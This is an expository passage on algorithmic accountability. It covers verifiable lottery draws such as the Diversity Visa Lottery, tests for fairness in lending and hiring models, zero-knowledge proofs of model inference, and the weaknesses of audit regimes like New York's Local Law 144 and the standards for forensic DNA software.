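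The discovery limits how many seeds the NSA could have chosen from. Two cryptographers had described an attack using a hypothetical class of weak curves, which would have required 2⁷⁰ seeds to choose from, or more than a billion trillion. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds. Even if the NSA could have chosen any of those seconds, and any of the first 16 suitable curves after each, it would have had only about a billion options, or 2³⁰. Valsorda concludes that this rules out the attack. The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why it left out the rest. The allowance of 16 curves is meant to cover this omission.

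A billion options were too few for the NSA because the weakness it would have been looking for was so rare, but they would be far too many for a lottery operator. If the director's nephew wins one draw in a hundred, a director who could choose the second at which the clock started the generator would need only a few minutes' worth of seconds to find one that made the nephew win. A lottery therefore needs a seed that its operator has no part in choosing.

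The suspicion was probably unfounded, but it did harm. Valsorda says practitioners had no serious concerns about the curves, but that speculation damaged confidence in sound systems, and Cook says it held back their adoption. The NSA could have avoided most of this harm by taking its seeds from a public draw.

### The Diversity Visa Lottery

Kroll and colleagues apply all these tools to the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the US State Department offers around 50,000 immigrant visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants. The department groups applicants by country of birth into six regions. A computer puts the applicants in each region in random order, and a formula based on recent immigration determines how many the department takes from the top of each list. These winners receive visas if they pass eligibility checks. In some years the department selects extra winners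 because others fail the checks or drop out.

Some applicants to the diversity visa lottery suspect the US government of picking people it favours. That suspicion can endanger winners at home, where others may treat a visa as proof of secret work for American agencies. The lottery therefore has to look random even to people who never entered it. The State Department also initially announced incorrect results for the 2012 lottery. Kroll and colleagues, citing a review by the department's deputy inspector general, attribute the error to "programming errors coupled with lax management".

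Publishing the code would not prove that the draw was fair. The program apparently took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so anyone who reran it would get different winners. Checking the result would also require the list of entrants, many of whom do not want others to know that they applied. The department could publish anonymous record numbers instead of names, but then an official could assign the winning numbers to friends after the draw.

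Kroll and colleagues sketch a better design and leave some choices open. One version would run like this:

1. Long before registration opens, the department publishes a commitment to its program in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, together with a random number of its own.
2. Applicants add a PIN of their choice to the form.
3. When registration closes, the department publishes commitments to all the applications.
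4. At a public ceremony, a ball machine supplies another random number.
5. The program combines both numbers with each application to give every entrant a rank number, and takes the lowest in each region.
6. The department announces the winners with a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed program, applied to the sealed applications and the two public numbers, gives this result.

Suppose a toy region has four entrants and two places. The department's number is 31 and the ceremony's is 58. The program adds the two numbers to each PIN, squares the sum and keeps the last three digits.

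| Entrant | PIN | Sum | Square | Rank number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | 17 | 106 | 11,236 | 236 | loses |
| Bilal | 42 | 131 | 17,161 | 161 | wins |
| Carmen | 63 | 152 | 23,104 | 104 | wins |
| Dmitri | 85 | 174 | 30,276 | 276 | loses |

If the balls had given 57 instead of 58, Amara and Carmen would have won. A real program would use a cryptographic hash instead of squaring, and would include the rest of the application as well as the PIN. The department must also finalize the applications before the ceremony, because otherwise it could adjust a friend's PIN until the friend won.

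Amara can work out her own rank number, and the proof shows that two entrants had lower ones without revealing who they were. Carmen can show suspicious officials at home that her place came from a number on a ball. An auditor can verify the draw without reading anyone's application. If someone challenges the result, a court can have the department open the commitments and rerun the program. Kroll and colleagues say that the decision on each application is then "fully explainable". That description fits a lottery, because a loser's rank number is the whole reason for losing.

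The proof alone would not have prevented the 2012 failure. If an error in the sealed program leads to the wrong list of winners, the proof is still valid, because the program did produce that list. Kroll and colleagues therefore also want an oversight body to confirm that the sealed code implements the statute, and the department to write the code so that this is feasible. If an error is found only after the draw, the department will have to hold another. It should have to demonstrate the error first, because otherwise it could cancel any draw whose winners it disliked.

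### Invented entrants

Kroll and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the design would not stop an insider from adding applications from people who do not exist and, if one of them won, giving the place to someone else. The proof would still be valid, because the invented applications would be among the sealed inputs.

Suppose a region has 100,000 real entrants and 1,000 places. An insider who adds 1,000 invented entries can expect about ten of them to win. Each real entrant's chance falls from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent, which nobody would notice.

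Kroll and colleagues call it "technically nontrivial" to prove that there are no extra entries, and refer readers to research on secure electronic voting. Election officials can compare the number of ballots with a register of the people who voted. But the lottery has no such register, and publishing one would reveal who had applied. An entrant can check that the list of commitments includes her own application, but there is nobody to notice that an invented person's entry is false.

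An overseer with confidential access could look for invented entries by contacting a random sample of entrants. If about 1 per cent of entries were invented, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time, though the overseer would have to tell an invented entrant from a real one who had moved or ignored the message. Comparing each winner's passport with the application sealed before the draw should also help, since the insider would then need a passport in the invented name. Both checks depend on people with access to private files, and the cryptography was supposed to reduce the need for such people.

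### A lottery that did not open

In 2026 applicants had a more basic complaint, that they could not register for the lottery. On 5 November 2025 the State Department said that it was changing the entry process and would announce a registration date for the 2027 lottery "as soon as practicable". On 23 December the administration suspended the issue of all diversity visas. Rahman (2026) reported in *Green card update* on 2 November 2026 that registration had still not opened.

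People who had won earlier draws went to court. Law360's *Trump Diversity Visa Freeze Lacked Basis, Judge Says* reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in Washington found that the government had given no reasoned explanation for its policy of refusing them visas. Days later, a judge in California agreed and temporarily set aside three policies behind the visa freeze, according to Law360's *Judge Temporarily Nixes 'Arbitrary' Pauses On Diversity Visas*.

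A separate case concerned the 2027 lottery. On 14 October a district court ordered the department to begin accepting registrations by 1 November, but an appeals court suspended the order on 29 October. It thought the law firm that brought the case was probably not among those the statute protects. The judges added that they did not endorse the department's conduct, and Rahman's earlier *Green Card Update* quotes them as saying that the department was "effectively canceling" the programme. On 1 November a Russian lawyer in Los Angeles who wants to enter the lottery filed a new lawsuit.

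Commitments and proofs would not have helped any of these people. The department could have used them to show that it had drawn the winners fairly, but the dispute was about whether it could refuse visas to the winners or decline to hold a draw. Judges had to decide that by examining the government's reasons and the statute.

Kroll and colleagues concede that justifying a rule is a separate challenge from proving that the operator followed it. The hospital score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have met all four assurances. Even if its operator had sealed the formula in advance, applied it to every patient and given each a valid proof, Black patients would still have had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score.

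## Verifying fairness and other properties of learned models

The hospital's operator could prove that it had scored every patient in the same way, but an auditor would also want to know whether the score was fair. For hand-written software, an auditor can turn a fairness requirement into a specification and check the program against it. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't work directly for a learned model, because no designer set its rule. The invented lender's model gives applicants with both advantages a score of 0.9 because 90 of 100 such borrowers repaid. An auditor can confirm that the training program calculated this correctly, but has no specification of what the score should have been.

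The past examples may also be unrepresentative. Kroll and colleagues give the example of the New York police's stop-and-frisk programme. From 2004 to 2012, 83 per cent of the stops were of Black or Hispanic people, who made up 52 per cent of residents, and 10 per cent were of White people, who made up 33 per cent. A model trained on these stops might associate Black or Hispanic traits with successful stops simply because the police had stopped so many more Black and Hispanic people. A prejudiced developer could choose skewed data on purpose and pass off the result as an accident, which Kroll and colleagues call "masking".

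### A public test for a secret model

Their answer is to specify a property that the model should have, instead of the rule itself. For the lender, this would work as follows:

1. Policymakers choose a property, and a regulator publishes a program that tests models for it.
2. The lender seals its trained model in a cryptographic commitment.
3. The lender runs the test program on the model and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that test(model) = pass for the model in the commitment.

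Everyone can read the test and argue about whether it is good, while the model stays secret. The method works for any property that a program can check, whether a programmer or a training run produced the model. If the lender retrains its model every month, it needs a new commitment and a new proof each time.

Developers can also train a model so that it is likely to pass verification. One method adds a penalty for unwanted behaviour to the error that training is meant to reduce. Another replaces each person in the data with one of a set of typical examples, assigned so that members of two groups are equally likely to get each one. A model that uses only the typical examples will approve both groups at the same rate.

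### Blindness to gender

The simplest property to test is blindness to an attribute such as gender. The test program could run the model on a file of applications, switch the gender on each one, run the model again, and fail the model if any decision changes.

Suppose another lender approves everyone who lives in postcode A and no one else. Sixty of its 100 male applicants live there, and 40 of its 100 female applicants do. The rule uses only the postcode, so changing an applicant's gender never changes the decision. The lender therefore passes the test, although it approves 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women. The postcode acts as a proxy for gender, as it more often does for race.

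The regulator could forbid the use of postcodes, but Kroll and colleagues point out that proxies often also contain useful information. A postcode may reflect differences in local policy that a lender has good reason to consider. The case for removing a proxy is stronger if other inputs would predict repayment equally well with less harm to the disadvantaged group.

Blindness to group membership can also make a model less accurate for a minority. Kroll and colleagues describe a social network that looks for fake profiles by checking whether a name is unique. This may work for most users with European names, who share a fairly small stock of first names and surnames. But some cultures value unique names, so the system would flag real people from those cultures more often. It could avoid this only by considering which group a name came from.

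### Equal approval rates

A regulator could test the results instead. Statistical parity requires the same approval rate in each group, so the test program would calculate

gap = |P(approve | man) − P(approve | woman)|

and compare it with a limit. The postcode lender has a gap of 0.2 and would fail if the limit were 0.05.

Equal approval rates do not show that a lender approved the right people. It could choose its male borrowers carefully and pick the same proportion of women at random. Women would then default more often, and a model trained on those loans would predict a higher risk of default for women. Similarly, Kroll and colleagues imagine a company that interviews equal proportions of minority and other applicants but invites only unqualified minority applicants.

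Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, adds that two biases can cancel out. A lender might give women extra points for a long residence and deduct as many from women who work part-time. The approval rates could then be equal even though the lender judged individual women by different rules from men. Ferrara proposes training a second model to predict each applicant's group from explanations of the first model's decisions. If it predicts better than chance, the first model treats the groups differently. This test is so strict that a lender that relied on income could fail it merely because men and women had different incomes.

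Another property, equal opportunity, requires that applicants who would repay be approved at the same rate in every group. Checking whether the postcode lender has this property takes facts about its applicants that are not in its model.

| Who would repay | Good male borrowers approved | Good female borrowers approved |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent of each group in every postcode | 48 of 80 (60%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
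| Everyone in A and nobody elsewhere | 60 of 60 (100%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |

The gap in approval rates is 20 percentage points in both cases. In the first, the postcode does not predict repayment, and the rule disadvantages women for no good reason. In the second, the rule makes no mistakes, and the lender could achieve statistical parity only by refusing men who would repay or lending to women who would not. Someone therefore has to decide which property matters before anyone can prove that a model has it.

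### Similar treatment for similar people

In 2012 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and four co-authors proposed comparing individuals instead of groups. As Kroll and colleagues describe it, their condition is that two people's chances of an outcome may differ by no more than the people themselves do. For two loan applicants, *x* and *y*, this means

|P(approve *x*) − P(approve *y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

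where *d* measures how different the applicants are for the purpose of the loan.

Whoever defines *d* decides whether the lender counts as fair under the condition. Two applicants with identical finances might live on opposite sides of the boundary of postcode A. The lender is certain to approve one and refuse the other, so their chances of approval differ by 1. If *d* depends only on finances, it is 0 for this pair and the lender violates the condition. The lender would comply if *d* were 1 for any two applicants on opposite sides of the boundary, even though approval rates would still be 60 and 40 per cent.

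Kroll and colleagues suggest that *d* might be a score. The first lender could use its own repayment score, so applicants who score 0.3 and 0.5 would differ by 0.2. But with a cut-off of 0.5, their chances of approval would differ by 1, which violates the condition. The lender could comply by approving each applicant with a probability equal to their score. It would then refuse one in ten of its best applicants and approve one in five of its worst, which few lenders would accept. The score may also be a poor measure of difference. If *d* were the hospital's cost score, a Black patient and a healthier White patient with the same score would count as identical.

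### Ricci and designing in advance

An operator that finds an unequal result may not be legally free to correct it. Kroll and colleagues base this argument on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court employment case. The city of New Haven had tried to design a promotion test for firefighters that did not discriminate by race, but minority candidates passed at about half the rate of White candidates. The city refused to certify the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Court held that an employer needs "a strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable before it takes this kind of race-conscious action. It did not object to considering fairness to all races while designing a test.

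Kroll and colleagues conclude that operators should design against discrimination from the start, because the law may prevent them from correcting it later. This is sensible advice, but *Ricci* may leave more room for correction than they suggest. The Court was concerned about candidates who had taken a test and expected the city to honour the results, whereas a lender that changes its model for next year's applicants does not take a loan away from anyone.

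American law has since become less favourable to correcting unequal results. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, and in July 2026 the health department removed it from its Title VI regulations. Operators therefore have less reason to fear federal action over an unequal result, and probably face more legal risk if they use race to correct one.

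Measuring a gap should be less risky than correcting it, but it still requires the operator to know which group each applicant belongs to. American lenders generally may not ask credit applicants about their race or sex. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that most of the techniques they describe need such data, at least during design, and that using them would require a change of policy.

### Proofs for small models

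Where the data exist, proving a property of a small model is already quick. In *FairZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a single processor core of a MacBook Air to produce zero-knowledge proofs covering a model's decisions on all 45,222 people in one dataset. The proof took 5.4 seconds for a logistic regression model, which adds up weighted inputs much like a scorecard, and 40 seconds for a small neural network. A lender with a points scorecard could therefore prove its exact gap in approval rates across a large set of applicants with very little computing time.

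Proofs of this kind take longer as the model and the number of cases grow. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate of 115 days for an earlier method on a network with 42.5 million parameters, the numbers set by training. Their own method took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million. It calculates an upper limit on the gap from the network's weights and from summary statistics, such as the difference between the groups' average incomes, without running the network on any cases.

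The limit is too loose to guarantee anything. A gap in approval rates cannot be more than 1, but the limit was about 57 for one network with a gap of 0.095 and about 55 for another with a gap of 0.007. Zhang and colleagues present the limit as a score to compare with the scores of similar public models. In their experiments it fell as the gap fell, so it may be useful as a rough indicator. But a regulator cannot use it to check whether a lender's gap is below five percentage points.

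### Proofs for language models

Work on verifying language models has mostly focused on inference, the calculation that produces an output from an input. Proving inference can still be slow. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving that GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, had processed 16 tokens took about 526 seconds on ordinary processors. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) offers a method that is much faster than zkLLM, an older system, but gives up zkLLM's purely cryptographic guarantee.

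Two systems published in November 2026 can handle much larger models. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes one that proves a model's whole reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces the other, FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a response.

| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
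| Parameters in the model tested | 7 billion | 32 billion | 400 billion, of which about 17 billion are active for each token |
| Text covered by one proof | One inference | 4,096 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Time to produce a proof | 388 seconds | 92.5 seconds | About 9 seconds, in batches of 24 |
| Time to check it | 2.4 seconds | 19 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No | Yes |

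Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for the model used to test FlashProve took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. A Sable proof costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens and still takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference itself. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 72 to 94 times normal GPU use.

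An audit could still be practical. Suppose a bank has a 400-billion-parameter model answer "approve" or "refuse" to 3,120 test applications, enough to detect a gap of five percentage points. If each application is 1,024 tokens long, FlashProve would need about eight hours on one graphics processor to prove all the answers, and the auditor would need about 15 hours to check the proofs one after another. By default, FlashProve proves only which next token the model assigns the highest probability, but that is enough for a one-token answer.

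It would not be enough for a model that writes pages of reasoning before it decides. Sable can prove replies of up to 16,384 tokens, but it does not keep the model secret. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, and therefore intends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

A fairness proof covers only one version of the model, so the bank would also have to use that exact version. Both systems work with a version that does all its arithmetic in whole numbers, because ordinary rounding can give different results on different machines. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original only 86.3 per cent of the time.

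FlashProve's own code raises a similar problem. Its developers wrote machine-checked proofs that the protocol is sound, but according to Pogorelec, they do not promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code match.

Leading companies seldom publish the sizes of their models, so it is hard to tell how far this is from the largest ones. Anthropic ran its published tests on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, rather than on its own Claude. Size alone no longer seems to be the main obstacle. However, with an overhead of 72 to 94 times, a company is unlikely to prove every reply, and neither system can yet prove long replies from secret models.

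Proving how a company trained a model is much harder. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years. They consider proving the full training of a large language model impractical with current techniques, so they prove a result about the finished model instead.

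In one method, the auditor chooses a measure, such as the difference in the model's prediction error between two groups. The auditor reveals the test data only after the developer has committed to the model, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit the data. Producing the proofs for a model with 13 billion parameters took 131 seconds, which covers the main operations but not a complete audit.

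### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose the postcode lender proves that it approves men and women at the same rate on a file of 100 men and 100 women. If half of each group in the file live in postcode A, the lender approves 50 of each and the proof is valid, but the rates among its real applicants are still 60 and 40 per cent. Zhang and colleagues give the same warning about proofs based on a single dataset. They use summary statistics instead, but national census figures may not describe the people who apply to a particular lender. The auditor should therefore draw the test file from real applicants after the lender has committed to its model.

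The proof also would not reveal whether the data in the file are false. The data may be incomplete as well. To check equal opportunity, for example, the auditor has to know which refused applicants would have repaid. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a system should occasionally approve people it would otherwise reject and track what happens. The lender would make some bad loans but gain the missing evidence.

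A lender could also prove that one model is fair and then use another, unless it proves that each decision came from the fair model. These proofs take little compute for a scorecard but more for a language model, so there the auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample of decisions, chosen after the lender has sealed them. Constantin notes that outside evaluators could use FlashProve to confirm that the model they test is the one the company is serving. The auditor would still need a complete list of the lender's models, because a lender may use more than one. SCHUFA, for example, kept using other scores alongside the one it published. Staff who can overrule the model may also introduce a bias that no test of the model would detect.

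Finally, the property being verified may be the wrong one. The hospital score would have passed a test for blindness to race, and probably also one for equal accuracy in predicting costs, because neither test measures patients' health. Kroll and colleagues do not think technologists can define fairness in advance for every case, or that any fixed rule can guarantee compliance with anti-discrimination law. They expect courts and other overseers will often have to judge a system's fairness after it has made its decisions.

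## Audit in practice: access, standards and consequences

A court judging a system after it has made its decisions needs usable evidence and a rule to apply. Kroll and colleagues end their article with advice to the programmers, lawmakers and judges who would have to supply these.

### Advice to programmers, lawmakers and judges

Programmers like to work from a complete specification, and many define a bug as anything that departs from it, but laws seldom provide such a specification. Legislators who cannot agree on details often pass vaguer wording that a majority will accept. They may also want a law to cover unforeseen situations, or they may not know which remedy works best. American courts then settle the meaning case by case. Kroll and colleagues therefore advise programmers to build systems that a court can review later, not just systems that match the original specification. If a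 lender seals every version of its model and keeps the inputs to every decision, a judge who rules on what the law requires two years from now can still apply that ruling to loans refused today.

Vague laws cause more trouble when software applies them. Someone has to turn a word like "reasonable" into code, and if the legislature and agencies don't define it, a programmer will, probably without knowing much about the policy or answering to voters. That decision then governs every case until someone rewrites the program. Kroll and colleagues suggest that lawmakers keep the broad standard but add narrow rules naming the properties the software must have, and require developers to make those properties provable. A credit law could forbid unfair discrimination in general and also require lenders to prove that changing an applicant's sex never changes the decision. Lawmakers could also give software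 an expiry date to force a review, although Kroll and colleagues admit that this may not lead to real reconsideration.

Few judges can evaluate software, so in practice the operator or outside experts may end up deciding whether the operator obeyed the law. A court can appoint its own technical expert, known as a special master. It must also decide whether to trust the technical tools. American courts took years to accept DNA evidence, and since 1993 federal judges have had to consider whether a scientific method has been tested and peer reviewed. Secrecy need not prevent a judgment, because courts already decide cases without hearsay or illegally obtained evidence. Kroll and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could push private firms to use proofs by requiring firms that don't use them to disclose their code and inputs, at least to a court.

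### New York City's law on hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has prohibited employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), penalties start at $500 for a first violation.

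The auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each racial and gender group by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most frequently selected group. If a tool advances 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8. The law does not require a particular ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 has complied, though a rejected candidate might use the figure in a claim under another law.

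The law also leaves much of the audit undefined. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that auditors may examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process, and must decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. If a tool advances men and women at the same rate but recruiters then reject most of the women, an audit of the tool alone would still give a perfect ratio of 1. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) reviewed audits done under the law and raised concerns about its metrics, the groups it covers and the reliability of the data. They work for Eticas, which developed software for these audits, so they know the practical problems but also have a product to promote.

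*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 audits published in the law's first six months. That number is hard to interpret, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. A job applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, does not use such a tool, or has concluded that its tool falls outside the definition.

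The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, also had trouble telling whether employers were complying. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the New York State Comptroller examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the department had found one. The potential violations are unproven, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. In a summary reprinted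 by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller's office said the department struggled most when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit.

The law therefore gave employers a reason to publish nothing, since a poor ratio would give critics evidence and not publishing carried only a small risk of a small fine. The city has promised improvements, and New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, but a study does not make anyone comply. The city has a similar problem with its own software, since it relies on its agencies to disclose which AI tools they use, as City & State (2026) reported in August.

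### DNA software that met the standard

When a crime-scene sample contains DNA from several people, many American forensic laboratories compare it with a suspect's DNA using software that calculates a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means that the results are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unknown person did. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say that 91 American laboratories use it and that it has featured in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide.

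A laboratory must test such software before using it in real cases. The tests are supposed to establish which kinds of sample the laboratory can analyse reliably. ASB 018, a standard published in 2020, sets out what the tests should cover. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), Jin, Asemota and colleagues checked five test reports on STRmix from four laboratories, more than 280 pages in all, against the standard. They treated each "shall" as a requirement and read ambiguous requirements as permissively as possible, and on that reading all five reports complied. Three of the reports were older than the standard, so those laboratories could have met it without changing anything.

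None of the five reports used the errors it recorded to rule out any kind of sample. The Maryland State Police found false positive rates of up to 1.3 per cent and false negative rates of up to 16 per cent, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected". The reports often did not define acceptable performance. The standard does not require laboratories to define it, only to "address" accuracy and related measures.

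The tests could also miss mistakes by the software's users. Before running the program, an analyst must estimate how many people contributed to the sample. In one New York City report, analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and some of the software's false negatives occurred in such cases. Two other laboratories tested the program using the true number, which nobody knows in a real case. The standard allows this because it has separate requirements for accuracy and user input, so a laboratory can meet both without testing how the input affects accuracy.

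Jin and colleagues examined only five of the roughly 100 reports they expect exist. They read the standard permissively, so their results show what it allows rather than what a strict accreditor would accept. Two of the five co-authors frequently testify as experts in cases involving such software, which gives them inside knowledge but also a professional interest. Anyone can check the paper's main findings against the published reports, however.

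Judges have used this kind of evidence both to exclude software's results and to admit them. In the federal cases *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, courts excluded the results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratories' own tests had established. In *Anderson*, the court counted a program's compliance with ASB 018 and a similar set of guidelines in favour of admitting its results. If reports as thin as these five can comply, compliance is weak evidence of reliability. Critics call it "audit washing" when an audit gives a system credibility it does not deserve.

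One reply is to write stricter standards. Jin and colleagues want standards to specify who must do each task, the minimum required, and which steps must come first. They would also have people from outside the laboratories, such as defence lawyers, help draft them. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practising auditors, proposes audits against fixed criteria, as in financial auditing. Its criteria for Local Law 144 cover governance and risk assessment as well as unequal results. Specific criteria make it harder to pass by only "considering" a problem, but they can still be the wrong ones, as accuracy in predicting costs was for the hospital score.

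### Records and the people behind them

Two of the DNA reports carry the software developer's copyright, which suggests that the developer did some of the testing the laboratory was supposed to do. ASB 018 often states what a study must include but not who must do it. If a test turns out to be inadequate, the laboratory and the developer can each blame the other.

Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) proposes a way to connect technical records with the people responsible. Kroll uses "traceability" to mean being able to tell how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose. A log of the hospital score might show a patient's data and her result. To make the score traceable, its makers would also have to record why they chose costs as the target and how they made that decision. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly calls for records that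 link outcomes to design choices, data and responsible parties.

Such a record identifies whom to question, but someone still has to judge the answer. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) argues that a traced record cannot settle whether a decision was justified. Records can also point to the wrong person. Kroll (2020) warns in a set of slides about people whose only role is to take the blame when a system fails. If a hospital's records named only the nurse who followed the score, an investigator might blame the nurse, who had no say in what the score predicted.

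Keeping records can change the work they describe. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) discusses employers that measure office attendance by counting badge taps at the door. Some employees tap in and leave soon afterwards. Amazon responded by counting only visits of at least two hours. An employer with a complete record of badge taps may still know less than it thinks about who is working in the office.

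To see how common such effects were, Chappidi and colleagues recruited 400 people with software experience through Prolific, a paid research platform, and surveyed 100 of them who had worked with algorithmic systems. The respondents came from 21 countries. Of these, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the changes positive. But 23 said employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described colleagues who altered large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. Almost half said their organisation also used the records to monitor or improve staff performance.

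Most respondents had no more than five years' experience, and all described their own workplaces, so the survey cannot show how common evasion is elsewhere. But it does show that an auditor should not assume complete records are honest. If the company had made a cryptographic commitment to its data by publishing a hash of its records every night, the auditor could have seen that the files changed before the audit. A hash cannot reveal a figure that was false when first entered. Employees have less reason to enter false figures if managers cannot use audit records against them, so a company could keep those records out of performance reviews.

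### Trade secrets and whistleblowers

An operator may also refuse to show its records to outsiders. A North Carolina law required makers of electronic voting machines to deposit their source code with a state-approved agent. Diebold, one of these companies, refused in 2005 and eventually withdrew from the state. In New Jersey, a court ordered the developer of a breathalyser to disclose its code. A check for catastrophic errors had been switched off, so the device could appear to work while running invalid code.

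Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that trade secrecy often prevents people from enforcing their civil rights, and that legislators have been too reluctant to act. Katyal therefore looks for remedies inside companies. A company would publish an impact statement that identifies the groups a system might affect, examines how errors affect each one, and considers less discriminatory alternatives. Compliance staff would be separate from the programmers.

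A company might write such a statement to suit itself, so Katyal also relies on whistleblowers. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also protects disclosures in sealed court filings. Whistleblowers can therefore alert someone able to act without revealing the secret to competitors. In figures Katyal cites, employees' tips led to the discovery of nearly 40 per cent of fraud cases, and internal audits to 16.5 per cent.

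An employee can probably notice fraud more easily than a biased model. Employees of the company that made the hospital score could have found its fault only by comparing the health of many patients. Katyal acknowledges that it can be hard to know whether a system is unlawful, that code reveals little without data, and that companies may respond by letting fewer employees see the code. Whistleblower protection also depends on what the law forbids, so it became less useful in cases like the hospital score when the US health department ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI.

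### Auditors whom the operator pays

An auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Employers covered by Local Law 144 commission their own audits, and the DNA laboratories tested software they wanted to use, with a report template from its developers. But a ban on audits paid for by operators would leave many systems unchecked, because outsiders often cannot get the access they need. Rules on financial disclosure and cooling-off periods would reduce the conflict of interest. A regulator could go further by choosing the auditor and billing the operator. The special masters that Kroll and colleagues recommend have a similar advantage, since the court appoints them and neither side can replace them for an unwelcome answer.

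Outside auditors avoid the conflict but have to persuade someone else to act. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, credits outside audits such as ProPublica's with a pivotal role in mobilising campaigns against harmful systems. These campaigns may persuade legislators to pass a law or a customer to cancel a contract.

### When a finding changed something

The known cases differ in who received the finding and what they could do about it.

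| Finding | Who could act on it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's own reviewers found that a planned hiring algorithm discriminated against women | Amazon | It abandoned the algorithm |
| Obermeyer and colleagues traced the hospital score's bias to its cost target | The manufacturer | It confirmed the bias on national data, and a new target cut the measured gap by 84 per cent |
| DNA samples in two federal cases fell outside the range the laboratories had tested | The judges | They excluded the results |
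| Five DNA software reports recorded errors without calling any of them unacceptable | The laboratories | They set no limits on which samples to analyse |
| State auditors found 17 potential violations of Local Law 144 where the city had found one | The city | It promised improvements |

These few cases cannot show how often audits succeed, partly because operators seldom publish internal reviews. They do suggest that independence matters less than the power to act on the findings. Amazon's reviewers worked for the company they were checking, but Amazon could cancel the project. The State Comptroller was independent of the city but could only make recommendations.

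A finding also has to show what should change. Obermeyer and colleagues identified the prediction target as the cause and had tested alternatives, so the manufacturer knew what to replace. The judges in the DNA cases could compare a sample with a stated range. A false negative rate of 16 per cent helps a judge much less if nobody has said what rate would be too high.

An audit finding is also more likely to have consequences if someone with an interest in it knows about it. A defendant has good reason to point out that a sample lies outside the tested range. Rejected job candidates have a similar reason to point out a poor impact ratio, but the Comptroller found that they often do not know that software screened them.

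New York City could change its law to meet these conditions. It could require every large employer to declare whether it uses a hiring tool, so that a missing declaration would be a violation the department could easily detect. It could also set an impact ratio below which an employer must justify the tool or stop using it, and require employers to send each rejected candidate a link to the audit. A cryptographic proof could then show the candidate that the audited tool was the one that screened her.
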